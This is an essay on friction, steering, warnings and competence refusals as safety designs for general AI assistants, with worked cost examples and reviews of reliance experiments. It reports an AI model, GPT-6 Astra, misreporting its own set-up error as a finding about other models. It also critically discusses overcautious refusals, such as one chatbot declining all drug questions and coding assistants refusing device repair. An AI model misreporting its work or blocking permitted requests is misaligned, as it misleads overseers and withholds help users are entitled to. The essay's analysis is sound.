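# Friction and Task Steering as Safety Measures in General AI Assistants

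## What friction and steering mean for a general assistant

A general AI assistant is a system that a company offers for open-ended use in ordinary language. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People ask them to draft letters, write software, explain a tax form or interpret a symptom, and some assistants can also act for the user, for example by sending an email or placing an order. No company can test its assistant on everything that users will ask of it. Companies test some kinds of task carefully, some a little, and a great many not at all. Friction and steering are ways of designing the product so that people stay closer to the tested tasks. Friction deliberately makes certain uses slower or harder, while steering moves people toward some uses and away from others.

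A general assistant needs friction or steering because its answers all sound alike. It will describe a common headache tablet and a rare interaction between two heart drugs in the same fluent prose, without showing users which topics it was tested on. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how language models express certainty, adds that a model's internal probabilities may match its real error rate quite well, but this doesn't help users, who never see those probabilities and judge by the wording.

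Asking a model how sure it is is of limited help in spotting wrong answers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) audited a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model was the best grounded of those compared on its intended task. On general factual questions, however, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 whether it was right or wrong, and about 68% of its factual answers were both highly confident and false. Models that run on a phone or laptop are small, and larger ones know more, but overconfidence is not limited to this model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also found that confidence was largely independent of accuracy. Models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when the user had supplied them, but up to 60% when they had produced the answers themselves.

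*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 everyday questions about two common painkillers. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the benchmark's rules prohibit, and they stated nearly the same confidence when wrong as when right. Five of the eight were fairly small open-weight models, so these figures don't show how the best systems would perform. Taking a prohibited dose because a model approved it is a clear case of overreliance, which means accepting a wrong output or relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants.

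### Validated use, friction and competence refusals

A validated use is a kind of task on which someone has tested the system, under realistic conditions, and found it good enough for a stated purpose. Product law has a similar idea, intended purpose, which depends on how the maker presents the product. It is hard to decide how narrowly to define a kind of task. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* compared three chatbots on Thai drug-information queries. ChatGPT got every question right on general product information and on side effects, but all three chatbots did badly on children's medicines, herbal supplements and the identification of drugs. Each category had only four questions, so the results are indicative at best, but they suggest that a maker who tested "medicines" as one subject could easily misjudge which tasks the system does well enough.

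In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) define friction in chatbot conversations as intentional constraints that slow, limit or redirect how people request, see or use a model's replies. They sorted 73 designs from 24 earlier papers and found that most require something extra from the user, delay or withhold access, or change the form of what the system shows.

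Chen and Gero also separate useful friction from obstruction. Friction is useful when it directs the user's effort toward the task, their own reasoning or the content of the reply. They rejected prototypes that shook the text or replaced nouns with symbols, because readers would have spent their effort deciphering the text. By that standard, asking patients to list everything they take before the assistant replies is useful friction, since the right answer depends on the list. A thirty-second countdown is harder to defend. Researchers call a step that makes people think before they can see or accept an AI's answer a cognitive forcing function.

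An assistant can steer people without slowing them down. For example, its opening screen could have a "health" button that leads to a version of the assistant with its own tests.

An assistant may refuse a request because answering could do harm, as with instructions for building a bomb, or because it would probably get the answer wrong, as with calculating an infant's dose. The second kind is called a competence refusal. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) built a taxonomy of 16 refusal categories around this distinction. The "should not" categories include illegality and privacy, while the "cannot" categories cover missing skills, missing information, faulty premises and kinds of input or output that the model lacks. The researchers found that earlier taxonomies and test sets had often dealt only with "should not" refusals.

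However, "cannot" does not quite describe competence refusals. A model without image output is unable to draw, but any language model can produce a paragraph about two medicines. The difficult tasks are those it completes fluently but badly. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, treats wrong medication dosages as "execution errors", separate from harmful instructions. Its remedies for execution errors include expressing uncertainty and giving users what they need to decide for themselves. It reserves outright refusal mostly for harmful requests. If an instruction is beyond the assistant's capabilities, the assistant should say so and do the rest, refusing only when it has no way to proceed.

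### Four designs on one question

Suppose a user who takes the antidepressant escitalopram asks whether it is safe to take aspirin too. The combination can raise the risk of bleeding. A developer who doubts the assistant's knowledge of drug interactions has four main design options.

The mildest measure is a warning. The assistant answers as before and adds that it can make mistakes and that a pharmacist should check the answer. The user loses nothing, but the answer is no better. If the same warning appears under every reply, including those on well-tested subjects, the user learns nothing from it about this particular answer.

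A confirmation step is a prompt that requires a person to approve an action before the system takes it. It applies when the assistant is acting as an agent and is about to order the aspirin from an online pharmacy. The assistant shows the product, quantity and price, then waits for the user's approval. This catches a wrong item or an order the user never meant to place. It does not catch the drug interaction unless the prompt mentions the escitalopram, because a user who doesn't know about the risk will approve the order. Showing prompts too often also risks habituation, in which people pay less attention to a warning or prompt as it is repeated.

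The maker could instead build a scoped mode, a version or setting of the assistant limited to one purpose, with its own rules, data or tests. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is a commercial example. The mechanism is easier to see in MIND, a small research system built to answer patients' questions about escitalopram and nothing else (Hish, Nagendran and Compton, 2026, *Performance of a domain-specific large language model in answering patient questions*). MIND matches each question against patient-education material from seven authoritative sources, adds the closest passages to the prompt, and writes its reply from them. If the material doesn't contain an answer, it replies that none is available.

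MIND answered 38 of 50 common questions, and ChatGPT answered all 50. Most questions about drug interactions fell outside MIND's material, and its developers thought it right to leave those to a clinician. But MIND did answer one about an elderly patient on aspirin and two other drugs, so its scope was not clearly defined. Ten psychiatrists rated both models' answers to the 38 questions without knowing which model had written each one. They judged MIND's answers complete more often (70.3% against 56.3%) and accurate slightly less often (71.6% against 78.9%), with no real difference in safety. Overall, they preferred ChatGPT's answers 57.6% of the time.

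That is a modest gain for a narrower product. The most interesting comparison is missing, because nobody rated ChatGPT's answers to the 12 questions that MIND declined. Without those ratings, Hish and colleagues can't show whether the limit withheld sound answers for no benefit or spared users poor ones, as a scope is meant to do.

The last design is the competence refusal. Here, the assistant declines to judge the combination and refers the user to a pharmacist. Makers can also apply this kind of refusal to a whole subject. *Testing the knowledge of artificial intelligence chatbots in pharmacology* tried eight chatbots in August 2024, and one, ChatRTX, declined all questions about drugs or medical treatment. The other seven correctly answered between 19 and 27 of 30 questions on antifungal drugs. Refusing the whole subject avoids their errors but also withholds their correct answers, which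 were the majority.

Finer judgement is possible but hard to tune. When Kousar and colleagues told eight models to check the dose, the timing and any missing details before answering, all eight approved fewer prohibited doses. GPT-5.4-mini stopped approving them altogether, but its overall accuracy fell to 30.9%, a little worse than answering "yes" to everything, because it called so many answerable questions ambiguous.

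### Where the idea comes from

Safety engineers have long treated systems as safe only under stated conditions. The current term for these conditions, "operational design domain", comes from self-driving cars, where it means the set of conditions under which an automated driving system is designed to work. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes the standard definition, which covers the environment, geography, time of day and features of the traffic and the road. Because nobody can list every situation a car will meet, engineers first set the boundary of the domain and then choose tests that cover the essential scenarios inside it.

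Heidy Khlaaf proposed extending this to AI in general. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, she observes that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties without asking where people will use it. For general models, this makes risk assessment "intractable", in her word, because they have too many applications. A car that is safe on a highway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or a storm. Likewise, aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no standard procedure certifies a "generic" vehicle for all domains.

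Her remedy is to describe an AI system's operating conditions under five headings: the application, the people involved, the ways harm could enter or spread, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors then work through the headings, identify hazards, and score each by its probability and severity. A general model needs a separate assessment for each intended use. Under this scheme, "Can I take these two together?" is assessed differently when a pharmacist asks it with the patient's record open than when the patient asks it.

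Khlaaf also argues that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what its designers intended, whereas safety engineers ask whether the system harms anyone, even when it works exactly as specified. An assistant built to answer every question helpfully meets its specification when it answers the question about aspirin, whether or not the answer harms the patient.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls the two traditions downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety assesses a product in the setting where it is used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail residents, while the same robot in a factory mainly needs a reliable way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. Upstream safety examines the model apart from any particular use, for example to find out whether it could evade human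 control or help someone make a biological weapon. Developers run tests, have experts attack the model, and retrain it on what they find.

Upstream and downstream assessments can give very different impressions of the same system. Downstream engineers may aim for fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, while upstream tests may report that attacks get past a model's safeguards tens of percent of the time. McDermid and colleagues say that whether that rate is alarming depends on the context of use, which the upstream frameworks largely leave out.

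Their analysis fits a general assistant least well. When a company adapts a model for ship navigation, somebody has to argue that the finished system is safe, but no such company is involved when a member of the public questions a general assistant directly. Even when one is involved, general-purpose models can be too complex for the established context-specific methods, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) report in *What's Your Context*. It is also harder to keep a general assistant within a set context. A car can be kept off roads it was not built for, but a conversation about recipes can turn to medicines in a single sentence.

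### Three positions

One response is to limit use to what has been validated. Khlaaf takes this position, as do El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*. They point out that medicine would never give a general practitioner more freedom to operate on an eye than an ophthalmologist. They call a system general if outsiders can ask it to do many tasks, whatever its inner workings, so a vast model that offers one well-specified service still counts as specialised. They acknowledge that the best case for generality comes from statistical theory, which shows that learning from pooled data can beat learning each subject separately. They reply that pooling takes more computation and assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, when real data raise problems of privacy and deliberate poisoning. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) reaches a similar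 conclusion about AI agents, holding that the person using the system must validate it at the level of the application.

Others would rather improve the model or automate the checks, and interrupt people less. In their view, fixed boundaries reflect the weaknesses of earlier systems. For example, OpenAI once instructed its models to show their working before answering hard calculations, but newer models learn to do this in training (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). *The Polite Liar* argues that training should also teach models to express doubt when they are uncertain, which would address the cause of their uniform tone. Filters and second models can also check an answer before the user sees it.

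The evidence for this is mixed. In the painkiller test, giving the eight models the label facts made all of them more accurate, but six became worse at noticing when a question lacked essential information. A simple automatic checker built on the dosing rules could process only 16.5% of the questions. McDermid and colleagues warn that an AI and the AI guarding it may fail in the same way at the same time, unless they differ in model and training data. OpenAI acknowledges that the assistant rarely knows the user's full situation, and better models alone will not change that. The assistant can ask about conditions such as kidney disease, but it cannot allow for one that nobody has mentioned.

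The third position is that adults should be free to choose. The *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a tool for empowering people and aims to maximise their autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. Rules that nobody can override are for serious dangers. Most of the rest are defaults that a user or developer can change, partly so that the company avoids being paternalistic. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) refers to freedom to explore and create "without arbitrary restrictions". There are still limits on what the assistant says and how. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a rule under which the assistant provides information without giving regulated advice. The user asking about aspirin would get the facts about bleeding and decide for themselves.

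Someone who cannot easily reach a doctor has good reason to prefer an assistant's answer to a bare referral. But they choose freely only if they know what sort of answer they are getting, and they cannot tell from a confident paragraph that the assistant has not been tested on the subject. A defender of user freedom can therefore accept a warning about the lack of testing, and even a question about what other medicines the user takes, while objecting to a refusal.

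## When an added step is worth its cost

Even a mild warning takes some of the user's time, and a refusal can withhold a correct answer. An added step has to prevent enough harm to outweigh the burden on everyone who encounters it, including the large majority whose requests would have gone well anyway.

An added step can prevent harm by making users think, for example by asking them to list their medicines. This works only if they can recognize the problem by thinking about it. A step can also send users to another source, such as a pharmacist or a scoped mode, which helps only if they can reach it and it is better. Finally, a step can block the act, which works regardless of what the user knows but also stops good requests.

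### Theories of positive friction

Software designers have mostly treated friction as a defect to remove. Chen and Schmidt (2024), in *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction*, argue that some friction benefits people. They classify it by whether it holds back an action or stimulates one, and by whether it serves a goal the person already has or opens up new possibilities. These two distinctions give four forms. Waiting periods support self-control. A dialog box that asks the user to reflect interrupts automatic behaviour. Tesla's Autosteer prompts action by requiring drivers to keep hold of the wheel. Slow checkout lanes trade efficiency for a chance to chat.

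Chen and Schmidt count ChatGPT's standing reminder to verify information as an aid to self-control, but that classification seems wrong. They describe self-control as a problem for people who know the downsides of an impulse and may give in anyway. Someone who accepts a bad answer about aspirin usually doesn't know it is wrong, so there is no impulse to resist.

They also point out a limit of friction aimed at users. The social network X asks people to read an article before sharing it, but this request does nothing about the article's author or the algorithm that promoted it.

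The legal scholar Brett Frischmann, interviewed in Speculative Friction's *The Case for Cognitive Speed Bumps*, describes friction as a burden that should bring some benefit, such as time to think or to notice an alternative. Frischmann compares it to traffic control on roads, where towns put speed bumps on certain residential streets and use other measures on highways, and nobody wants a bump every five yards. In this view, the hard part is deciding when and where to add friction. Decision theory offers a way to do that.

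### Acting, asking and holding back

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, Microsoft Research, 1999) gives a rule for software that has to decide whether to act for its user. It illustrates the rule with LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or draft the appointment.

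The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. Write *p* for the probability that the user wants the action. Each option has one utility if the user wants the action and another if not, and its expected utility is the average of the two, weighted by probability:

expected utility = *p* × (utility if wanted) + (1 − *p*) × (utility if unwanted)

Take an assistant that is about to order aspirin, with utilities invented for illustration:

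| Option | User wants the order | User does not want it |
|---|---|---|
| Place the order | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Asking is never the best option in hindsight. If the user wanted the order, the question wasted a moment, and if not, silence would have been better still. But asking is never very bad either, so it wins when the assistant is unsure. Setting the expected utilities of two options equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold between them:

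- Doing nothing and asking are equally good at *p* = 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5), or about 17%.
- Asking and acting are equally good at *p* = 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%.

Below 17% the assistant should leave the matter alone, above 89% it should place the order, and in between it should ask.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, which raises the probability required before acting. The required probability is lower when the user is in a hurry, because they lose more if the software fails to help. LookOut also let users set the two thresholds themselves, which fits the view that adults should choose their own level of protection.

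LookOut's questions were easy to answer because people know whether they want a meeting. It is harder to know whether aspirin is safe with escitalopram. Suppose the order is a mistake because the two drugs are unsafe together, and only one user in five would realise this when asked. The utility of asking about an unwanted order then falls from 0.8 to 0.16, because four times out of five the order still goes through. The range in which asking is best shrinks to between about 60% and 62%, so the confirmation step is no longer useful in practice.

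Applying the rule also requires an estimate of *p*. LookOut learned to estimate it from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling, and kept learning by tracking whether the user then opened the calendar. An assistant that answers a medical question seldom gets feedback on whether the answer was right, and its stated confidence is a poor substitute for that feedback. The maker therefore has to estimate the risk from tests on each kind of task.

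Another option Horvitz offers for uncertain cases is to do less but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. Similarly, an assistant could explain that aspirin and escitalopram both affect bleeding and leave the judgment about this patient to a pharmacist, which gives the user more than a refusal would.

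### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to warnings. In a hypothetical example, 50 out of 10,000 requests to an assistant lead to an error that wastes an hour of the user's time. A warning takes 5 seconds to read and prevents a fifth of the errors that would occur where it is shown.

If the warning appears every time, users spend 50,000 seconds (833 minutes) reading it. It prevents 10 errors, which saves 600 minutes, so users as a group would be better off without it.

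Now suppose the maker can identify the riskiest 1,000 requests, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. If only these requests carry a warning, users spend 83 minutes reading warnings and save 480 minutes. The universal warning took more time than it saved because users spent 750 minutes reading warnings on the other 9,000 requests and saved only 120.

In general, a warning is worth adding when it saves more time on average than it takes. The average time saved is the chance of an error, times the share of errors the warning prevents, times the time lost to an error. With these figures, the chance of an error has to be above 0.69%, or about 1 in 144. The average request is below that, at 1 in 200, while the riskiest requests are far above it, at 1 in 25.

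Targeting doesn't always win, as a few changes to the assumptions show:

| Design and assumption | Minutes spent | Minutes saved | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request | 833 | 600 | −233 |
| Riskiest 1,000 | 83 | 480 | +397 |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 83 | 60 | −23 |
| Riskiest 1,000, step takes 30 seconds | 500 | 480 | −20 |
| Riskiest 1,000, prevents 1 error in 50 | 83 | 48 | −35 |
| Every request, errors cost ten hours | 833 | 6,000 | +5,167 |
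| Riskiest 1,000, errors cost ten hours | 83 | 4,800 | +4,717 |

Targeting fails if the maker can't tell which requests are risky, but the maker only has to do modestly better than chance. A thousand requests picked at random would contain 5 errors, and the warning's benefits match its drawbacks once the chosen thousand contains 7. A long delay or a warning that hardly anyone acts on does more damage than mediocre targeting.

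Severe errors reverse the comparison. If an error wastes more than about six and a quarter hours, warning on every request is better, because preventing the two errors outside the risky group saves more time than everybody spends reading the warnings. Many medical errors are worse than that, and some can't be measured in hours. A maker who leaves drug interactions off the risky list because the assistant seldom gets them wrong has ignored how severe those errors can be.

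### How users respond

The example assumes that people read every warning with the same care and otherwise behave as before. They may not, and the arithmetic shows how much that would matter.

Readers are likely to become less attentive to a warning when real dangers are rare. If the warning appears on every request, 199 out of 200 showings are false alarms, and readers skip it more easily as they get used to it. Even in the risky group, 24 out of 25 are false alarms. The targeted warning can still break even when many readers ignore it, because it needs to prevent only 3.5% of the errors in that group. The universal warning would have to prevent 28% of errors, which is more than it prevents even when readers are most attentive.

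People may also take more risks when they feel protected, as economists have suggested might happen with child-resistant medicine caps. Selective warnings are more prone to this than universal ones because users may assume that an answer without a warning has passed a test. In the example, the 9,000 unmarked requests contain 10 errors. Seven more would cancel the gain from targeting, but no individual user would notice the error rate rising from 1 in 900 to about 1 in 530. A maker could detect the rise only by comparing unmarked requests from people who see warnings on other requests with those from people who don't, and would need a lot of requests to be sure.

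Some users who see the warning may take their risky requests to another assistant that has none. If that assistant is equally accurate, the benefit shrinks in proportion to the number who leave. If it makes twice as many errors, the benefit disappears once about one in seven has moved. At that point the maker's own records would be misleading, because errors on its product would drop from 40 to about 27, while the total across both products would still be about 39.

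It is harder to establish how many people actually switch. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) describes how two coding assistants, Claude Code and Codex, began refusing to help owners reverse-engineer their own devices, and links this to new tools that run AI on a user's own hardware. Such tools make switching possible, but we can't tell from their existence how many people have switched. Leaving also isn't always a loss, since friction works as intended when it leads a user to close the assistant and call a pharmacist.

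### The cost of wrongly blocked requests

Linford's device owners had a legitimate purpose and got no help. A competence refusal can leave people in the same position.

Suppose the maker in the example refuses the riskiest 1,000 requests instead of warning about them. That prevents all 40 errors and saves 2,400 minutes, five times as much as the warning. It also withholds 960 answers that would have caused no error. Refusing saves time overall only if users lose less than two and a half minutes, on average, for each of those withheld answers.

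A refusal may take little time from someone with a pharmacy downstairs or a doctor in the family, but an average hides how much more time other users lose. Suppose nine in ten of the 960 users lose one minute finding the answer elsewhere, and the other 96, who have no good alternative, lose half an hour each. The total loss is 3,744 minutes, which makes the refusal a bad policy, and those 96 people bear more than three quarters of it. They are also the least likely to show up in a maker's tests if the testers all have doctors they can call.

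The calculation also overstates the benefit of refusals because it assumes that people who are turned away make no errors elsewhere. Some will guess or ask a worse source. Referrals therefore need a separate test of whether users reach the named source and do better there. Without that evidence, giving the well-established part of the answer, as Horvitz's principle suggests, is usually easier to justify than giving nothing.

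### Validation that goes out of date

All of this relies on the maker knowing which requests are risky, but models change quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. At that rate, by the end of a year-long validation, the tested model's successors would handle tasks about ten times as long.

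The growth rate of METR's time horizons looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size would put yearly growth between about eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons are much less certain, because one plausible kind of systematic error would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

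A maker who insists on a year of testing will always be offering an old model or an untested one. Critics of fixed boundaries can fairly say that a list of validated uses would withhold abilities the assistant already has. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give an example from the research group Epoch AI, which tests models on its own staff's work. They dropped a basic chart-making task from the tests because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and Epoch has partly automated that step.

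But the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't imply reliability on every kind of task. A time horizon is the length of task an AI system completes half the time, and that success rate is too low for advice about medicines. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a horizon at 99% success would take many more tasks, all of them very short. It also describes METR's tasks as "cleaner" than real work and reports that AI agents did worse on messier ones. A tenfold increase in time horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

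Progress is also uneven. Developers can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the results. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. METR's update includes some tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the resulting evaluations useful.

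Epoch's tests of real work give the clearest reason to keep checking task by task. In October, the two leading models met 65% of the criteria Epoch applies to its employees, and did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one failure that would have been easy to miss, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with the tested models' output limit set so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them.

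Newer models followed within weeks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six in November, and none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of benchmark results. A maker who relied on that index would have judged them about equally fit for the job. The test used research and design tasks from a single organisation, with a demanding pass mark, so its results don't establish how well either model answers a question about aspirin. They do show that a high general score doesn't replace testing a model for its intended use.

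Figures from inside the AI companies suggest a similar gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with the length of tasks that models complete in the companies' own work, at 80% success. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is a commentator arguing a case, and the comparison uses extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements. Even so, a gap that large is a reason not to infer competence at everyday work from a benchmark trend.

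A new model can also make the warnings poorly targeted. If a successor in the invented example makes only 4 errors on the riskiest 1,000 requests instead of 40, but still makes 10 on the rest, the old warning takes 83 minutes and saves 48, and most of the remaining errors occur where no warning appears. The maker has to either rerun the tests and update the list for each new model, or keep the older, tested model for uses where an error would be serious. Short tests on narrow kinds of task make retesting feasible. A three-month test is less than one doubling out of date when it ends.

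## Experiments with warnings, forced reflection and delays

The worked example used a guess that a warning prevents a fifth of the errors it accompanies. Experiments may provide a better estimate. Researchers have tested warnings, questions that people must answer before they see the AI's output, and buttons and timers that make the output harder to reach. Most of the experiments measured reliance, meaning how often people adopt the AI's answer. Added steps often reduce reliance, but they improve people's final answers much less often.

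### Telling people how reliable the assistant is

The experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that users usually won't learn from experience where an assistant is weak. When people learned the right answer after each question, they adjusted to how helpful the model was. If they had also been very confident in their own answer, their reliance on a consistently unhelpful model fell to 21%, which was no longer significantly above chance. Without that feedback, they did not adjust. In the last trials, the model's advice still reversed people's beliefs 89% of the time when they had started out unsure and 44% of the time when they had started out confident.

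Someone who asks about aspirin and escitalopram gets no such feedback. A bleed weeks later could have several causes, and the absence of a bleed proves little. The user therefore has to learn how reliable the assistant is from someone who has tested it.

*Beyond "ChatGPT Can Make Mistakes"* (Welsch, 2026) compared several ways of helping people judge an assistant's competence and their own. The experiment had 917 participants and used 12 planning and organising problems. One group worked with a plain assistant. The others also had a reliability card for each task, contrasting replies, points at which to pause, or a period of reflection after each problem.

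The cards and the contrasting replies reduced overconfidence and brought people's estimates of accuracy closer to the truth. Across the whole set of problems, people's confidence was also a better indicator of which answers were right. However, Welsch could not establish that people did the tasks better, or that their confidence was, on average, a better indicator of which answers to the same problem were right.

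Users' judgement can improve while their performance stays the same. Suppose a card gives the assistant's error rate on drug interactions as 40%. A user who was 95% sure of the answer about aspirin might become only 60% sure, which is a fair estimate. But the card lowers confidence in every answer about interactions, including the correct ones, and a user with no better answer will probably keep the assistant's.

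Outside the laboratory, that user could call a pharmacist. An experiment that gives people no other source of help may therefore understate the value of a reliability card, although it is a fair test for users who have nobody to call.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), fits this explanation. People did consumer research with either an ordinary search tool or one based on a language model. On routine tasks, the two groups were about equally accurate. On a task that the model found difficult, almost half of its users made the wrong decision, while the vast majority of ordinary search users seem to have found what they needed. Both groups rated their results as equally reliable. When the researchers coloured the model's responses according to its confidence, people's accuracy rose significantly. Participants had a search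 tool in front of them, so they could search again when the colour showed low confidence.

A cue also has to differ between right and wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), an experiment with 308 people found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on incorrect ones. In a smaller study for the same paper, people described how they judged ChatGPT's answers. One said an explanation was good enough to go straight into a homework assignment, then rejected the answer to another task after noticing inconsistencies. Some replies contradicted themselves, including one in which Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo but both had hosted twice.

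A contradiction helps users judge whether an answer is reliable more than a polished explanation does, because at least one of the conflicting statements must be false. But if a model makes the same mistake consistently, its answers won't conflict, and the user can only try to bring out a contradiction by asking again in different words.

An assistant can deliberately produce disagreement by showing both sides of a question. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) tested this by having ChatGPT explain both why a claim was true and why it was false. People who saw both explanations relied on the model less when it was wrong than people who saw only one, but they did not judge the claims significantly more accurately than people who read retrieved passages. The model could argue convincingly for the wrong side, which left readers to choose between two fluent arguments.

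General notices have worked less well. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) describes research on AI advisers that organisations provide, in which warnings about hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) had weak and mixed effects. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had somewhat more success with verification tools, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. People trusted more conversational chatbots more, even when their information was badly wrong, but the tools made people more sceptical.

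In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study with more than 5,000 participants, indicators of confidence and sources changed people's first impressions of a chatbot's answer. Once people knew whether the answer was correct, the indicators had no detectable effect on whether they would recommend the chatbot. Their average rating was 3.32 after a correct answer and 1.6 after an incorrect one. A developer who honestly labels an answer as uncertain may therefore get little credit for it if the answer turns out to be wrong.

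### Relying less or relying better

Scepticism is useful only if people direct it at wrong answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) designed an experiment to separate general wariness from the ability to tell good advice from bad. They asked 400 crowdworkers to each answer two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimate how many beans were in two glass jars. Participants answered first on their own, then again after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o.

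One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with red and pink highlighting on the words the model had generated with the least certainty. The fourth saw the model's reasoning without its conclusion and had to work out what answer it supported.

Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. They divided the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both equally often and so cannot tell them apart. Some invented figures show why the ratio matters:

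| Group | Follows good advice | Follows bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 1.33 |
| Warning that makes people wary of everything | 60% | 45% | 1.33 |
| Warning that helps people tell the difference | 80% | 45% | 1.78 |

Both warnings reduce overreliance by the same amount, but the first also makes people reject a quarter of the good advice they used to follow. A researcher who measured only how often people followed bad advice would rate the two warnings equally.

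In the actual experiment, only the disclaimer significantly raised the ratio on the logic questions. The highlighting and the missing conclusion made people better at resisting bad advice, but also seemed to make them follow less of the good advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. No design improved the ratio on the jars. People needed significantly more time when the conclusion was missing, and the highlighting lowered their opinion of the advice. No design significantly changed the accuracy of people's final answers.

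Surprisingly, the plainest message, a disclaimer, did best. The result comes from two logic questions and roughly 170 decisions in each group. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, in sessions with a median length of under ten minutes. Bo and colleagues doubt that the effect would last, because people learn to ignore a notice that never changes.

People in the experiment got 36.0% of the logic questions right alone and 46.1% with advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had always sided with whichever was correct, their own answer or the advice, so they captured less than two-fifths of the possible gain. In some conditions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one, so asking how sure they felt would not have identified the mistakes.

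In the logic task, Bo and colleagues made half of the advice wrong. This is a sensible way to study bad advice, but it makes any design that simply makes people wary look better than it would if more of the advice were good. With the same invented figures as before, suppose the AI disagrees with users' first answers 1,000 times. If half of its advice is good, the warning that makes people wary of everything stops them following 75 pieces of bad advice and 100 pieces of good advice. If 90% is good, it stops them following only 15 pieces of bad advice and 180 pieces of good advice. The warning may still be worthwhile when bad advice could put someone in hospital, but it isn't for recipes and cover letters, and it becomes harder to justify as the model improves.

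### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions come from medicine and aviation, where staff work through checklists or stop for a "diagnostic time-out" before reaching a conclusion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. According to Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), the forcing steps significantly reduced overreliance compared with ordinary AI explanations, but people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. Designers have worried ever since that these steps only work if they are unpleasant.

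Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing steps on execution plans, the lists of proposed actions that many AI systems now write before starting a long task. A plan lets users check that the system has understood them, but users can accept a plausible plan as uncritically as a plausible answer. In the experiment, 214 participants completed writing tasks with an assistant that produced both a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

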